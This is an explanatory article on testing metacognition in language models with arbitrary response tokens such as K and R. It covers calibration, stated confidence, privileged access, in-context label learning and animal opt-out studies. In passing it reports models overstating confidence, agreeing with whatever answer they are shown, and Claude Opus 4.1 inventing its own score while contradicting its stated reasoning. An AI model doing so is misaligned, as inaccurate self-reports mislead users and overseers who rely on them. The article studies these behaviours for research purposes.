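# Testing metacognition in language models with arbitrary response tokens

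## Metacognition in language models, and why what a model says about itself is weak evidence

Metacognition means monitoring your own cognitive states and using that information to guide your behaviour. For example, a student uses metacognition when they skip an exam question because nothing comes to mind and spend the time on another. Researchers have tried for some years to find out whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do anything comparable, and the results depend heavily on how they test for it.

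Before a model answers a trivia question with four possible answers, an experimenter can write "How sure are you?" or "Output K if you would get this right, R if not." Both prompts are meant to elicit the same information. But people have replied to "How sure are you?" countless times in writing, and a model trained on that writing can reuse their replies, such as "fairly sure", "about 80%" or "I'm not certain, but". It has no such replies to reuse for K and R, because the experimenter made up their meanings for the test. If the model outputs R on exactly the questions it would get wrong, it has at least not copied a human phrase of doubt. It may still have guessed from surface features of the question that the question was hard, so the letters by themselves don't show that the model detected anything about its own internal state.

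Introspection is narrower than metacognition. It means learning about one's own state from that state itself rather than from evidence available to others. A self-report is a statement in ordinary language about one's own state, taken at face value.

### Probability, entropy and calibration

A language model reads and outputs text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, single letters or digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could output next. Suppose the four answers carry the letters A to D, and the model gives B a probability of 0.70 and the other letters 0.10 each. On another question it gives every letter 0.25. It outputs one letter in both cases, and someone who sees only the letter cannot tell the cases apart. Entropy puts the difference into a single number:

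H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Higher entropy means less certainty. The 0.70/0.10/0.10/0.10 split has an entropy of 1.36 bits, while the even split has 2 bits, the maximum for four options. A model that put all its probability on B would have an entropy of 0. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, measures a model's internal certainty by token probability and entropy.

The probabilities are of little use unless they are related to accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call a predictor calibrated if, of the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, a model that gives its top letter a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 questions should get 70 right, and is overconfident by 20 points if it gets 50. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration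 error (ECE), which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong. This happens, for example, when it assigns 0.70 confidence to every answer and gets 70% right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) therefore distinguishes calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One common measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level.

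Calibration is an old idea. Glenn Brier published a score for probabilistic forecasts in a meteorology journal in 1950, and by 2017 machine-learning researchers were checking the calibration of neural classifiers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used calibration to study what language models know about themselves. The largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

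### Three claims that are easy to run together

From a result like that it is a short slide to "models know what they know". Three separate claims lie along the way:

- The output probabilities carry information about correctness.
- The model can report that information.
- The model consults an internal state in order to report it.

The evidence about output probabilities is good, at least for base models, which have learnt only to predict text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are also calibrated over the meanings of their free-form answers, even at a billion parameters or fewer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used a test from decision science. As the evidence behind a choice gets stronger, a signal that reflects it should grow when the choice is correct and shrink when the choice is wrong. The difference between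 the scores of the answer options showed that pattern in four models that handle images and text.

A model can have information about whether its answers are correct without being able to report it. An image classifier can have perfectly calibrated probabilities but no way to state them, and some language models are nearly in that position. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Their internal representations still contain useful information about correctness.

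A model's report about itself can also be accurate without introspection. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The models did this well on questions like those they had trained on, and less reliably on other tasks. In a footnote, the researchers note that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. For example, a model could rate every question about the date of a software patch at 20% and every question about a capital city at 95%. Its ratings would rise and fall with its accuracy even though it had checked nothing about itself, and a person who had never seen the model could give the same ratings.

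### Where fitting confidence language can come from

People often hedge when they write about obscure dates but seldom when they write about capital cities. A model that predicts text well has to learn such patterns, so we would expect it to express doubt about the appropriate questions whether or not it can introspect. For this reason, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports". A convincing introspective reply may come from introspective passages in the training data that match the prompt.

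Training on human approval adds a different pressure, towards sounding confident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained further to produce answers with a high predicted reward. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so the preference data favour confident assertion. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar bias in the reward models themselves, which gave high-confidence responses higher scores regardless of quality. Benchmarks also favour confident answers because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help.

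Ackerman's earlier interim report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, combines the two pressures. It says a model's stated confidence may come from a prediction of how likely, or how desirable, that rating would be in the context. The model learns what is likely from human text and what is desirable from human approval. These can differ, because a model trained only on human text would learn to sound about as unsure as people do, while training on approval would teach it to sound surer.

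### How well ratings and hedges match internal confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models whose weights anyone can download. Instruction tuning is the further training that makes a text predictor follow requests. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering 57 subjects. The table gives calibration errors, with the tuned models tested in their normal chat format.

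| Model | Base, answer probabilities | Tuned, answer probabilities | Tuned, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

For the last column, the researchers asked for a percentage on each of the four options in turn, three of which are wrong. A model that said 100% every time would score 0.75. Several of these models come close to that, which suggests that they were mostly agreeing with whatever answer they were shown.

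The same researchers then varied only who had supposedly given the answer. In 2022, Kadavath's team had remarked that their models could not tell tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied. Chat formatting now marks the difference by putting the user's words in one slot and the assistant's in another. When an answer sat in the assistant's slot, stated confidence averaged 18 points higher as a percentage, and 27 points higher in words ("low", "somewhat high" and so on), than when the identical answer sat in the user's slot. Such a rating is a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer, even if the formatting shifts some internal confidence and the rating follows it faithfully.

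*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that models overstate their confidence. Across its models, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same items. One of the models, Gemma 3 4B, got only 16% of its answers right, which leaves a lot of room for a gap of that size. In a well-known 2023 result, however, stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities of RLHF-trained models. Later studies disagreed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure is better calibrated can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Developers' own documents are little help in settling this for newer systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and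 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

People usually express doubt with words like "probably" rather than numbers. A model might use "probably" consistently even if it doesn't mean the same thing by it as a person does. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each sentence a model produced, they sampled further answers to the same question and counted the share that did not contradict the sentence. They used this share as a stand-in for the model's internal confidence, which they did not measure directly. Averaging it over all the sentences with "I think" gives the confidence that the model attaches to that phrase on that dataset.

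Within a dataset, the confidence behind each hedge was fairly steady. Averages from one part of the dataset predicted the confidence behind hedged sentences in another part with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was larger across datasets, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. The ranking of the phrases seemed more stable, in large part because Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as a marker of its own. When they removed that marker, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B.

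Most of the phrases also stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which can make a model look better than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the lowest cross-dataset errors, 0.12, but its phrases differed so little in confidence that there was little room for error, and their order was unstable even with the unhedged sentences included (a correlation of 0.32). Whether a model hedges at all carries some information about its internal confidence, but the particular hedge it picks adds little.

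### From reports to arbitrary responses

There is some evidence that stated confidence is more than imitation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B and found a confidence signal in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The signal appeared at the line break right after the answer, before the model produced its rating. When they copied the activations at that spot from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the rating dropped, though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence trial had no such effect. The signal also did more than reflect the token probabilities, which explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38.0%.

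A stated rating can therefore depend on an internal evaluation. The setting was also more favorable than the MMLU test above, since Gemma rated its own trivia answers using described classes of confidence, and its calibration error was 0.12. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense. It appears to assess how well an answer fits a question, and a model could presumably assess someone else's answer the same way.

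Other work suggests why a model can report its confidence poorly even when it has a real internal signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that stated confidence and confidence derived from token probabilities are partly independent, and treats both as lossy readouts of a richer internal representation. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the calibration signal and the stated-confidence signal lie along perpendicular directions in a model's activations. A model could then have good information about its likely errors but base its answer of "80%" on something else. Only an experimenter with access to the activations could check, because the answer would look the same either way.

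Ackerman's approach instead works from outside the model and changes the response. Ackerman asked models to rate their confidence on a lettered scale, and compared the ratings with the same models' choices in a game where they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The ratings were mostly more closely related to surface cues than the choices were. Surface cues are features of a question, such as its topic or length, that hint at its difficulty. In most cases, the ratings were also less closely related than the choices to baseline entropy, the entropy over the options when the model first answered the question.

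The remedy, in Ackerman's words, is to require models "to map their metacognitive knowledge, if they have it, to arbitrary and novel responses". For one test only, the experimenter sets a rule that ties a state of the model to a symbol or action that doesn't have that meaning in ordinary text, as with K and R. This arbitrary response mapping is meant to put the model out-of-distribution, in a situation unlike its training examples, where a memorised reply is unlikely to fit. If the model has no usable signal about itself and can't judge the difficulty from the question, its choices of K and R should be unrelated to its errors.

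## What an arbitrary response rules out, and what it leaves open

Suppose a model passes the K and R test, meaning it outputs R mainly on the questions it gets wrong. At least five explanations fit that result.

- The model has learned which confidence words go with which kinds of question.
- Training has taught it to sound modest, or able, wherever people approve of that.
- It judges difficulty from surface cues.
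- It has memorised facts about its own abilities, for example that language models miscount letters or know nothing of events after their training ended.
- It has real access to its own state.

Arbitrary responses most weaken the explanation that a model is reusing human expressions of confidence, since there are no human replies in K and R to reuse. But the model could still rely on human hedging indirectly. The instruction explains R in English, so the model could infer that people would express doubt about, say, a medieval bishop, and translate "doubt" into R. It would then be using obscurity as a surface cue, having learned what is obscure from human hedging.

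Training for approval also has less influence on the choice of R, because R doesn't sound modest. But R still means "I would get this wrong", and a model could avoid it for that reason. Ackerman saw a similar bias in the game where models could pass a question to a teammate. OpenAI's models leaned significantly towards answering, with one exception across four models, two question sets and two presentations. A steady bias like this affects how often a model picks a response, but doesn't help it pick that response for the right questions. The bias is therefore more likely to hide access than to imitate it, unless it varies by topic.

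Requiring an arbitrary response does not rule out the use of surface cues. A model that judges difficulty from surface features of the question can respond with R, a pass, or any other symbol. We can sometimes detect this when the cue is misleading. Several of the models Ackerman tested passed more often on factual questions with a numeric answer, although they did better than average on those questions. When the cue is accurate, a model's choices look the same whether they are based on the cue or on access to its internal states.

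Arbitrary responses also don't rule out that a model is relying on memorised facts about its own abilities. Ackerman accepts that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are good and bad at. The counterargument is that models from many developers succeed, and do just as well on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for. This isn't decisive, because a model could also have memorised that it is bad at obscure facts. But that wouldn't help it separate the obscure questions it gets right from equally obscure ones it gets wrong, so the most informative comparisons are between questions of the same kind.

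### Privileged access

A model has privileged access if it has information about its own state that an observer of its input and output cannot recover. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that introspection requires privileged access. They were replying to Comşa and Shanahan, who count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state caused the report. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person reports a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else in the room could have learned of the fever by reading the thermometer.

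Song and colleagues instead propose that a process counts as introspection, even if it sometimes makes mistakes, when it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than a third party with no inside knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less.

A model that outputs R because of a question's topic doesn't meet this criterion, since anyone who reads the question can do the same with no more computation. It is harder to judge a model that outputs R because it detects a near-tie between two of its candidate answers. An observer who sees only the question and the letter can't find the tie, but one who may run the model and read its answer probabilities can find it with about as much computation as the model uses. So whether a result shows privileged access depends on what the third party is allowed to do.

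Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires privileged access, but that the model must also represent something about its own processing.

The way language models are trained gives some reason to expect that they have little access of any kind to their internal states. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that base models learn to predict text written by others, and that looking at their own activations would do little to improve those predictions. Training on human approval mostly rewards knowing what users like. Training on maths and code with checkable answers might reward some self-monitoring, but a model can often tell that a line of reasoning isn't working by rereading the text.

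### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 100 models, each of which uses exactly one method. Twenty have access to their own state, 40 rely on word association and 40 rely on cues. (Memorised facts can count as cues here, since changing the symbol does nothing about either.)

First, all 100 take a test in English. Suppose 70% of the models with access pass, along with 60% of each of the other groups. That makes 14 + 24 + 24 = 62 passes, and 14 of the 62 come from models with access. So if we know only that a model passed, the probability that it has access is 14/62, or about 0.23, barely above the 0.20 we started with. In general, by Bayes' rule:

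P(access | pass) = P(access) × P(pass | access) / P(pass)

If the experimenter replaces the English reply with K and R, only 10% of the word-association models pass. Total passes drop to 14 + 4 + 24 = 42, and the share of passing models that have access rises to 0.33. If controls for surface cues also cut the cue users' pass rate to 10%, only 22 models pass, and that share rises to 0.64.

So far the example has assumed that K and R are as easy to use as English. If the mapping is hard to follow, some models with access will fail for that reason alone. In the last two rows of the table, the pass rate for models with access drops to 0.5.

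| Test | Pass rate: access | Pass rate: word association | Pass rate: cues | P(access) after a pass | P(access) after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reply | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Arbitrary response | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrary response, cues controlled | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Arbitrary response, hard mapping | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Arbitrary response, hard mapping, cues controlled | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

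With the hard mapping and no control for cues, a pass is only slightly better evidence of access than a pass in English (0.26 against 0.23). Controlling for cues makes a much bigger difference than changing the symbol. Even if K and R stopped every word-association model from passing, the share of passing models with access would only reach 0.37, because 24 cue users would pass alongside the 14 models with access. Repeating the test with new symbols wouldn't exclude the cue users, since they can translate "looks hard" into those symbols too.

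The hard mapping produces more false negatives. Ten of the 20 models with access fail, up from six, so a researcher who read every failure as a lack of access would be wrong about half of the models that have it.

The table assumes that the mapping is hard only for models with access, although cue users have to follow it too. If the cue users' pass rate fell in the same proportion, from 0.6 to about 0.43, the probability of access given a pass without cue control would be 0.32 rather than 0.26. A hard mapping may therefore weaken a pass as evidence of access less than the table suggests, but it would still produce false negatives.

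A model could also have access to its own state and not use it. As *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes, a model has mostly learned to continue other people's first-person text, and has little reason to treat "I" or "you" as referring to itself. It might then answer the K and R question for the character it is writing rather than for itself.

### Whether models can follow a new mapping

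The expected number of false negatives depends partly on whether models can use unfamiliar symbols at all. Researchers have tested this through in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The tasks didn't involve self-knowledge, so they are a useful check on the ability to map answers to symbols alone.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports experiments in which models saw 16 labelled examples of each class and then labelled a new one. In one condition, unrelated labels replaced the meaningful ones, so that a negative film review was labelled "foo" and a positive one "bar". Large models lost little accuracy compared with the ordinary labels, while small ones lost a lot. Only the largest models could do some of the tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another,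 Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion.

They also flipped the labels, so that "negative" stood for positive reviews, but still scored the models against the true labels. A model that followed the flip perfectly would score close to zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models often stayed at or above chance, which means they kept using the words in their ordinary sense.

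Instruction tuning made models better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. With unrelated labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter PaLM did 9.6% better than the untuned version. With flipped labels, a model that follows them scores below chance. An untuned PaLM model got down to 31%, but the tuned ones never went below chance. Chat models are instruction-tuned, so this is a reason to give them K and R rather than a reversed "sure" and "unsure".

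A later paper, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023), tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at every number of examples that would fit in the prompt, and its results did not support the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. But even with a full prompt, the models remained much less certain about flipped labels than about normal ones, and the gap had stopped shrinking. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but then made no further difference.

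The models learned the arbitrary labels A and B more slowly than the normal labels and faster than the flipped ones, and about equally easily whichever letter stood for "positive". Kossen and colleagues also had the models tell two authors apart by their private messages, which could not have been in the training data. All but one of the models did better than chance, so models can learn both a distinction and its labels from the prompt.

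The evidence is mixed on whether very small models can learn flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), predictions matched inverted sentiment labels only 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two datasets, which is about chance. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a context. The evidence is clearer for arbitrary labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that learned invented labels such as foo and bar from a dozen examples or fewer.

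So a large current model is unlikely to have trouble with the symbols themselves. It is less clear that it can use them equally well for metacognition. When a model labels film reviews, the sentiment is in the text. K and R are supposed to label something that isn't in the text, and a model could be good at labelling reviews without having anything for K and R to label.

### Why meaningless symbols are better than redefined words

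An experimenter could also give familiar words new meanings for the test, for example by telling the model to output "river" when it would get a question right. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured how much a word's old meaning interferes with a new one. For example, a prompt would define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". Wang compared the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", which fits the ordinary meaning. A control prompt was identical except that it defined a neutral word, such as "class", as "forest".

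The familiar word reduced the advantage of the defined answer in all 11 models tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The average reduction ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats (a unit of log-probability), so the odds in favour of the defined answer fell by a factor of about 4 to 15. The effect was largest for arbitrary pairings such as "apple means river" (3.97 nats) and smallest for opposites such as "small means big" (1.16 nats), though the prompts for opposites were also worded differently.

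Interference on this scale doesn't necessarily make a model answer wrongly. In the "doctor" example, one small Gemma model favoured "forest" by an average of 16.6 nats with neutral words and 8.0 nats with "doctor", so "forest" was still by far the more likely response. But a metacognitive signal may be much weaker than an explicit definition, in which case the same interference could determine the response. Letters such as K and R have fewer associations that could interfere.

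### Explained and learned mappings

The K and R prompt states its rule in English. This reduces false negatives because the rule is easy to follow, but it also reintroduces the language of confidence. A model given the phrase "if you would get this right" can treat the prompt as an ordinary question about confidence and convert its answer to K or R at the end. A 10% pass rate for word association is therefore optimistic for this kind of prompt.

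The alternative is to let the model learn the rule from examples. The experimenter lists questions followed by K or R, according to whether the model got each one right beforehand, and never mentions confidence. Some researchers instead compute the labels from the model's own activations. Without a rule in English, the model has nothing to convert into K or R. But if questions about software patches keep getting R in the examples, the model can learn that pattern without learning anything about itself.

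Gao and Gao's study of foo and bar shows how easily this could happen. In their models, the position of each label in the prompt stored both the label and the class of the sentence before it. The model compared the class of a new sentence with the stored classes and copied the labels whose classes matched. Swapping one example sentence for one of the opposite class moved the model's preference between the labels by 2.87 nats, while swapping it for another of the same class moved it by only 0.08. The preference therefore depended mainly on the kind of text that came before each label. If the same mechanism handles K and R, it could sort questions into obscure and famous ones just as well as it sorts sentences into complaints and compliments.

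A failure is also harder to interpret when the mapping is learned, because the model may have metacognitive access but fail to associate the labels with its own accuracy.

### Arbitrary responses and arbitrary targets

K and R are arbitrary responses, but they report whether the model will get a question right, which is an ordinary thing to report. It has a common English name, and the question contains many clues to it. With an arbitrary target, the experimenter makes up the state itself, or picks it at random, so that the model can't infer it from common sense or the input.

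The target of a model's report can be arbitrary even when the response is in English. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly drawn weights, which never appeared in the training data. When the trained model was asked how much weight it gave each attribute, its reports correlated with its choices at 0.54. An untrained model's reports were almost unrelated to those choices (0.10), so common sense about what people want can't explain the result. But training may have stored a description of the new preferences along with the preferences themselves, and the model may have simply recalled that memorised description.

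Singh and colleagues combined an arbitrary target with arbitrary labels. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, on randomly shuffled labels, so that the property corresponded to nothing in the text. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the probe's output from examples hardly better than it would have by always giving the more common label. It had done considerably better with the original labels, which followed the meaning of the text.

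An arbitrary target controls for surface cues, which an arbitrary response cannot do. However, it again risks false negatives, perhaps many. A model can use a signal of its own confidence, for instance to decide whether to answer, but it has no use for a random property of its activations. Failure to report the random property is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks access to its confidence.

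### Preferences for particular symbols

Models can prefer one symbol to another for reasons unrelated to the task. Kossen and colleagues cite earlier findings that models favour labels that were common in their training data or that appear often near the end of the prompt. Gao and Gao found about two dozen components in one model that make it less likely to choose whichever label came last. When they disabled these components, the model became biased towards the most recent label, so an unbiased response can depend on two opposing effects cancelling out. Models can also have such preferences among meaningful options. When Singh and colleagues asked models whether someone had altered their activations, their prompt, or neither, Qwen3 32B strongly favoured "neither" regardless of what had happened.

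A preference of this kind can look like metacognition if the experimenter scores only how often the model's letters match its results. If a model gets 80% of the questions right and always outputs K, its letters will match its results 80% of the time, even though they carry no information about which answers are right. One fix is to compare how often the model outputs K on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong. Here both rates are 100%, so the difference is zero.

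Another fix is to swap the mapping, so that K means "would get this right" half of the time and "would get this wrong" the other half. The model that always outputs K then agrees with its results 80% of the time under one mapping and 20% under the other, for an average of 50%.

Swapping the tokens' meanings also controls for preferences that depend on the question, which comparing rates can miss. For example, a model might output K more often after a question about potassium because K is the chemical symbol for potassium. If K means "I will answer correctly" and the model is good at chemistry, this preference will make the model look as if it can predict its own accuracy. After the swap, the same preference will make it look as if it expects to get those questions wrong. Averaging over both mappings roughly cancels the effect.

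Using several sets of symbols also helps, because a result that holds for K and R, for foo and bar, and for two made-up words is unlikely to come from the associations of any one symbol. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they replaced foo and bar with other unrelated labels. It helps too if each symbol is a single token, so that the experimenter can compare their probabilities directly. Whether a symbol is a single token isn't always obvious from its spelling. Of Gao and Gao's invented labels, only "zorp" was more than one token in some of their models.

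### Control tasks and single-token answers

A control task can show whether a model that fails has understood the mapping, which none of these measures does. It uses the same letters and format but doesn't require the model to report anything about itself, for example "Output K if the question names a person, R if not". If a model passes the control and fails the original test, the mapping wasn't the problem, and the failure is evidence against access to its own states. If it fails both, the original test provides little evidence about metacognition.

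Another control is to ask the model whether other people would answer correctly: "Output K if most college-educated people would get this right." Ackerman asked for an estimate of this kind on a lettered scale and used it to adjust for how hard the questions seemed. If a model's K and R responses about itself predict its errors no better than its responses about other people do, there is no reason to think it used anything beyond the question.

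However, this control can remove too much. People often judge how hard a question is for others by how hard they find it themselves, and a model might do something similar. Its estimate for other people would then partly reflect its own confidence, and adjusting for it would remove some of the signal the experimenter is looking for.

The experimenter should also ask for a single token, with no reasoning before it. Otherwise the model might write "This is about a patch number, which I'm unlikely to know" and then output R because of that sentence. Anyone who read the sentence could do the same, so the R would not show privileged access. Written reasoning is also unreliable evidence about the choice. When Ackerman's prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its own score from the practice phase of the game, and some of its decisions contradicted the reasoning it had just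 given. However, a single token leaves the model less computation for accessing its own state, which may again cause false negatives.

A single-token answer also creates a problem if the letter for passing competes with the letters for the answers, because the model can then pass on questions it is unsure about without monitoring its uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pass letter always has a probability of 0.30 and the four answers share the remaining 0.70. If the model gives one answer 70% of that share, that answer gets 0.49 and beats the pass letter. If the model divides the share evenly, each answer gets 0.175 and the pass letter wins.

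Ackerman considered this possibility and tested a version of the game in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or pass, then sees the question again if it chose to answer. In this version, the answers don't compete with the pass letter. The effect became smaller but generally did not disappear.

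## Tests of animals that cannot describe their own minds

Ackerman adapted the game in which a model answers a question or passes it to a teammate from comparative psychology, the study of the minds of different species. Because animals cannot report whether they are sure, researchers give them a lever, paddle or icon and arrange the rewards so that an animal gains by using it only when its answer would probably be wrong.

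In the first study of this kind, from 1995, a dolphin heard a tone and had to choose the left paddle if the frequency was 2,100 Hz and the right paddle if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, so some were easy to tell from the 2,100 Hz tone and others almost impossible. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one of 1,200 Hz. The dolphin seldom used this paddle after low tones, but used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton's 2009 review, uses the dolphin study to explain both the method and how it can mislead.

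### The opt-out design

Most later opt-out tests mix easy and hard trials and let the animal decline a trial, usually in return for a small but certain reward. On some trials the experimenter removes the option to decline. An animal that monitors its own knowledge should decline hard trials more often than easy ones, and should be more accurate on the trials it chooses to take than on those it cannot decline. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports both patterns in monkeys that had to remember which of two pictures had appeared first in a list.

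The forced trials show how well the animal does when it cannot decline. Suppose a monkey remembers the right picture on half of its trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. On forced trials it gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% right. If it declines trials at random, it will also get 62.5% of the trials it accepts right, but if it declines exactly when it has forgotten the picture, it will get 100% of them right.

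### Choosing before the test appears

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) tested two male rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture and waited. The test was then to find the same picture among others. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could take or decline the test, but had to choose before the test pictures appeared. On the other third, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned better food than declining did.

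*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, summarises the monkey results. The monkeys' memory got worse as the delay grew, and they declined more tests after long delays. But when they were free to decline, they remained accurate on the tests they took, even after long delays. This is hard to explain by a learned rule to decline after long delays, which would reduce the number of long-delay tests they took but would not make them more accurate on those tests. The monkeys seem to have distinguished trials on which they still remembered the picture from trials with equally long delays on which they didn't.

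This doesn't completely rule out external cues. Hampton pointed out in a 2009 review that a noise or an itch during the delay might disrupt a monkey's memory, and that the monkey could learn to decline after such distractions without checking whether it remembers anything.

Making the animal decide whether to take the test before it sees the options does remove two other cues. One is its own hesitation, since it can't hesitate between options it hasn't seen. Monkeys often look back and forth between the options when they don't know the answer, and they could otherwise learn to decline whenever they have done so.

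The other is response competition. If an animal sees the test and the decline option together, a strong memory makes it respond to the test at once. If its memory is weak, it isn't strongly inclined towards any answer, so it is more likely to decline. The same problem arises when a model spreads its probability over four answers, leaving the pass letter as the most probable response, as described in the previous section.

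This control affects the results. Pigeons failed when they had to choose in advance. When researchers gave orangutans and gorillas a similar choice about the location of hidden grapes, most of the apes that declined sensibly with the test in view stopped doing so when the choice came first. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) notes that only one animal in each experiment still succeeded. The evidence for rhesus monkeys is better. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* tested six monkeys, and their judgments were accurate in both kinds of memory task, whether they made them during the delay or at the test.

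### Betting on an answer and transferring the bet to new tasks

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2006), Kornell, Son and Terrace had rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had already given. The monkeys had previously learned to bet in perceptual tasks such as picking the longest of several lines. In the memory task, they saw six pictures one at a time, then nine together, and had to touch the only one that had been among the six. Before they found out whether they were right, they chose between two icons. The high-risk icon won three tokens if the answer was correct and lost three if it was wrong, while the low-risk icon always won one. The monkeys could exchange the tokens for food.

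If p is the probability that the answer is right, a high-risk bet wins on average

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens.

A high bet earns more on average than the single sure token only if p, the monkey's chance of being correct, is above 2/3, so a monkey that wants as many tokens as possible should bet high only when it is fairly confident. A monkey touching pictures at random would be right one time in nine. The monkeys chose the high-risk icon more often after correct answers than after errors. In a second experiment, they learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

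The icons are an arbitrary response mapping that the monkeys learned from rewards rather than instructions. As with K and R labels learned from examples, a monkey might learn the wrong rule. While betting on lines, it could learn to choose the low-risk icon whenever two lines are almost the same length. It would earn plenty of tokens this way without needing to consult its own confidence.

Transfer tests can detect such rules. A rule about line lengths is useless in a task with remembered pictures, so if the monkey's bets still match its accuracy, something the two tasks share must be guiding the bets. The match has to appear early, before rewards in the new task could teach the monkey a new rule. Transfer tests are the animal counterpart of out-of-distribution tests of language models.

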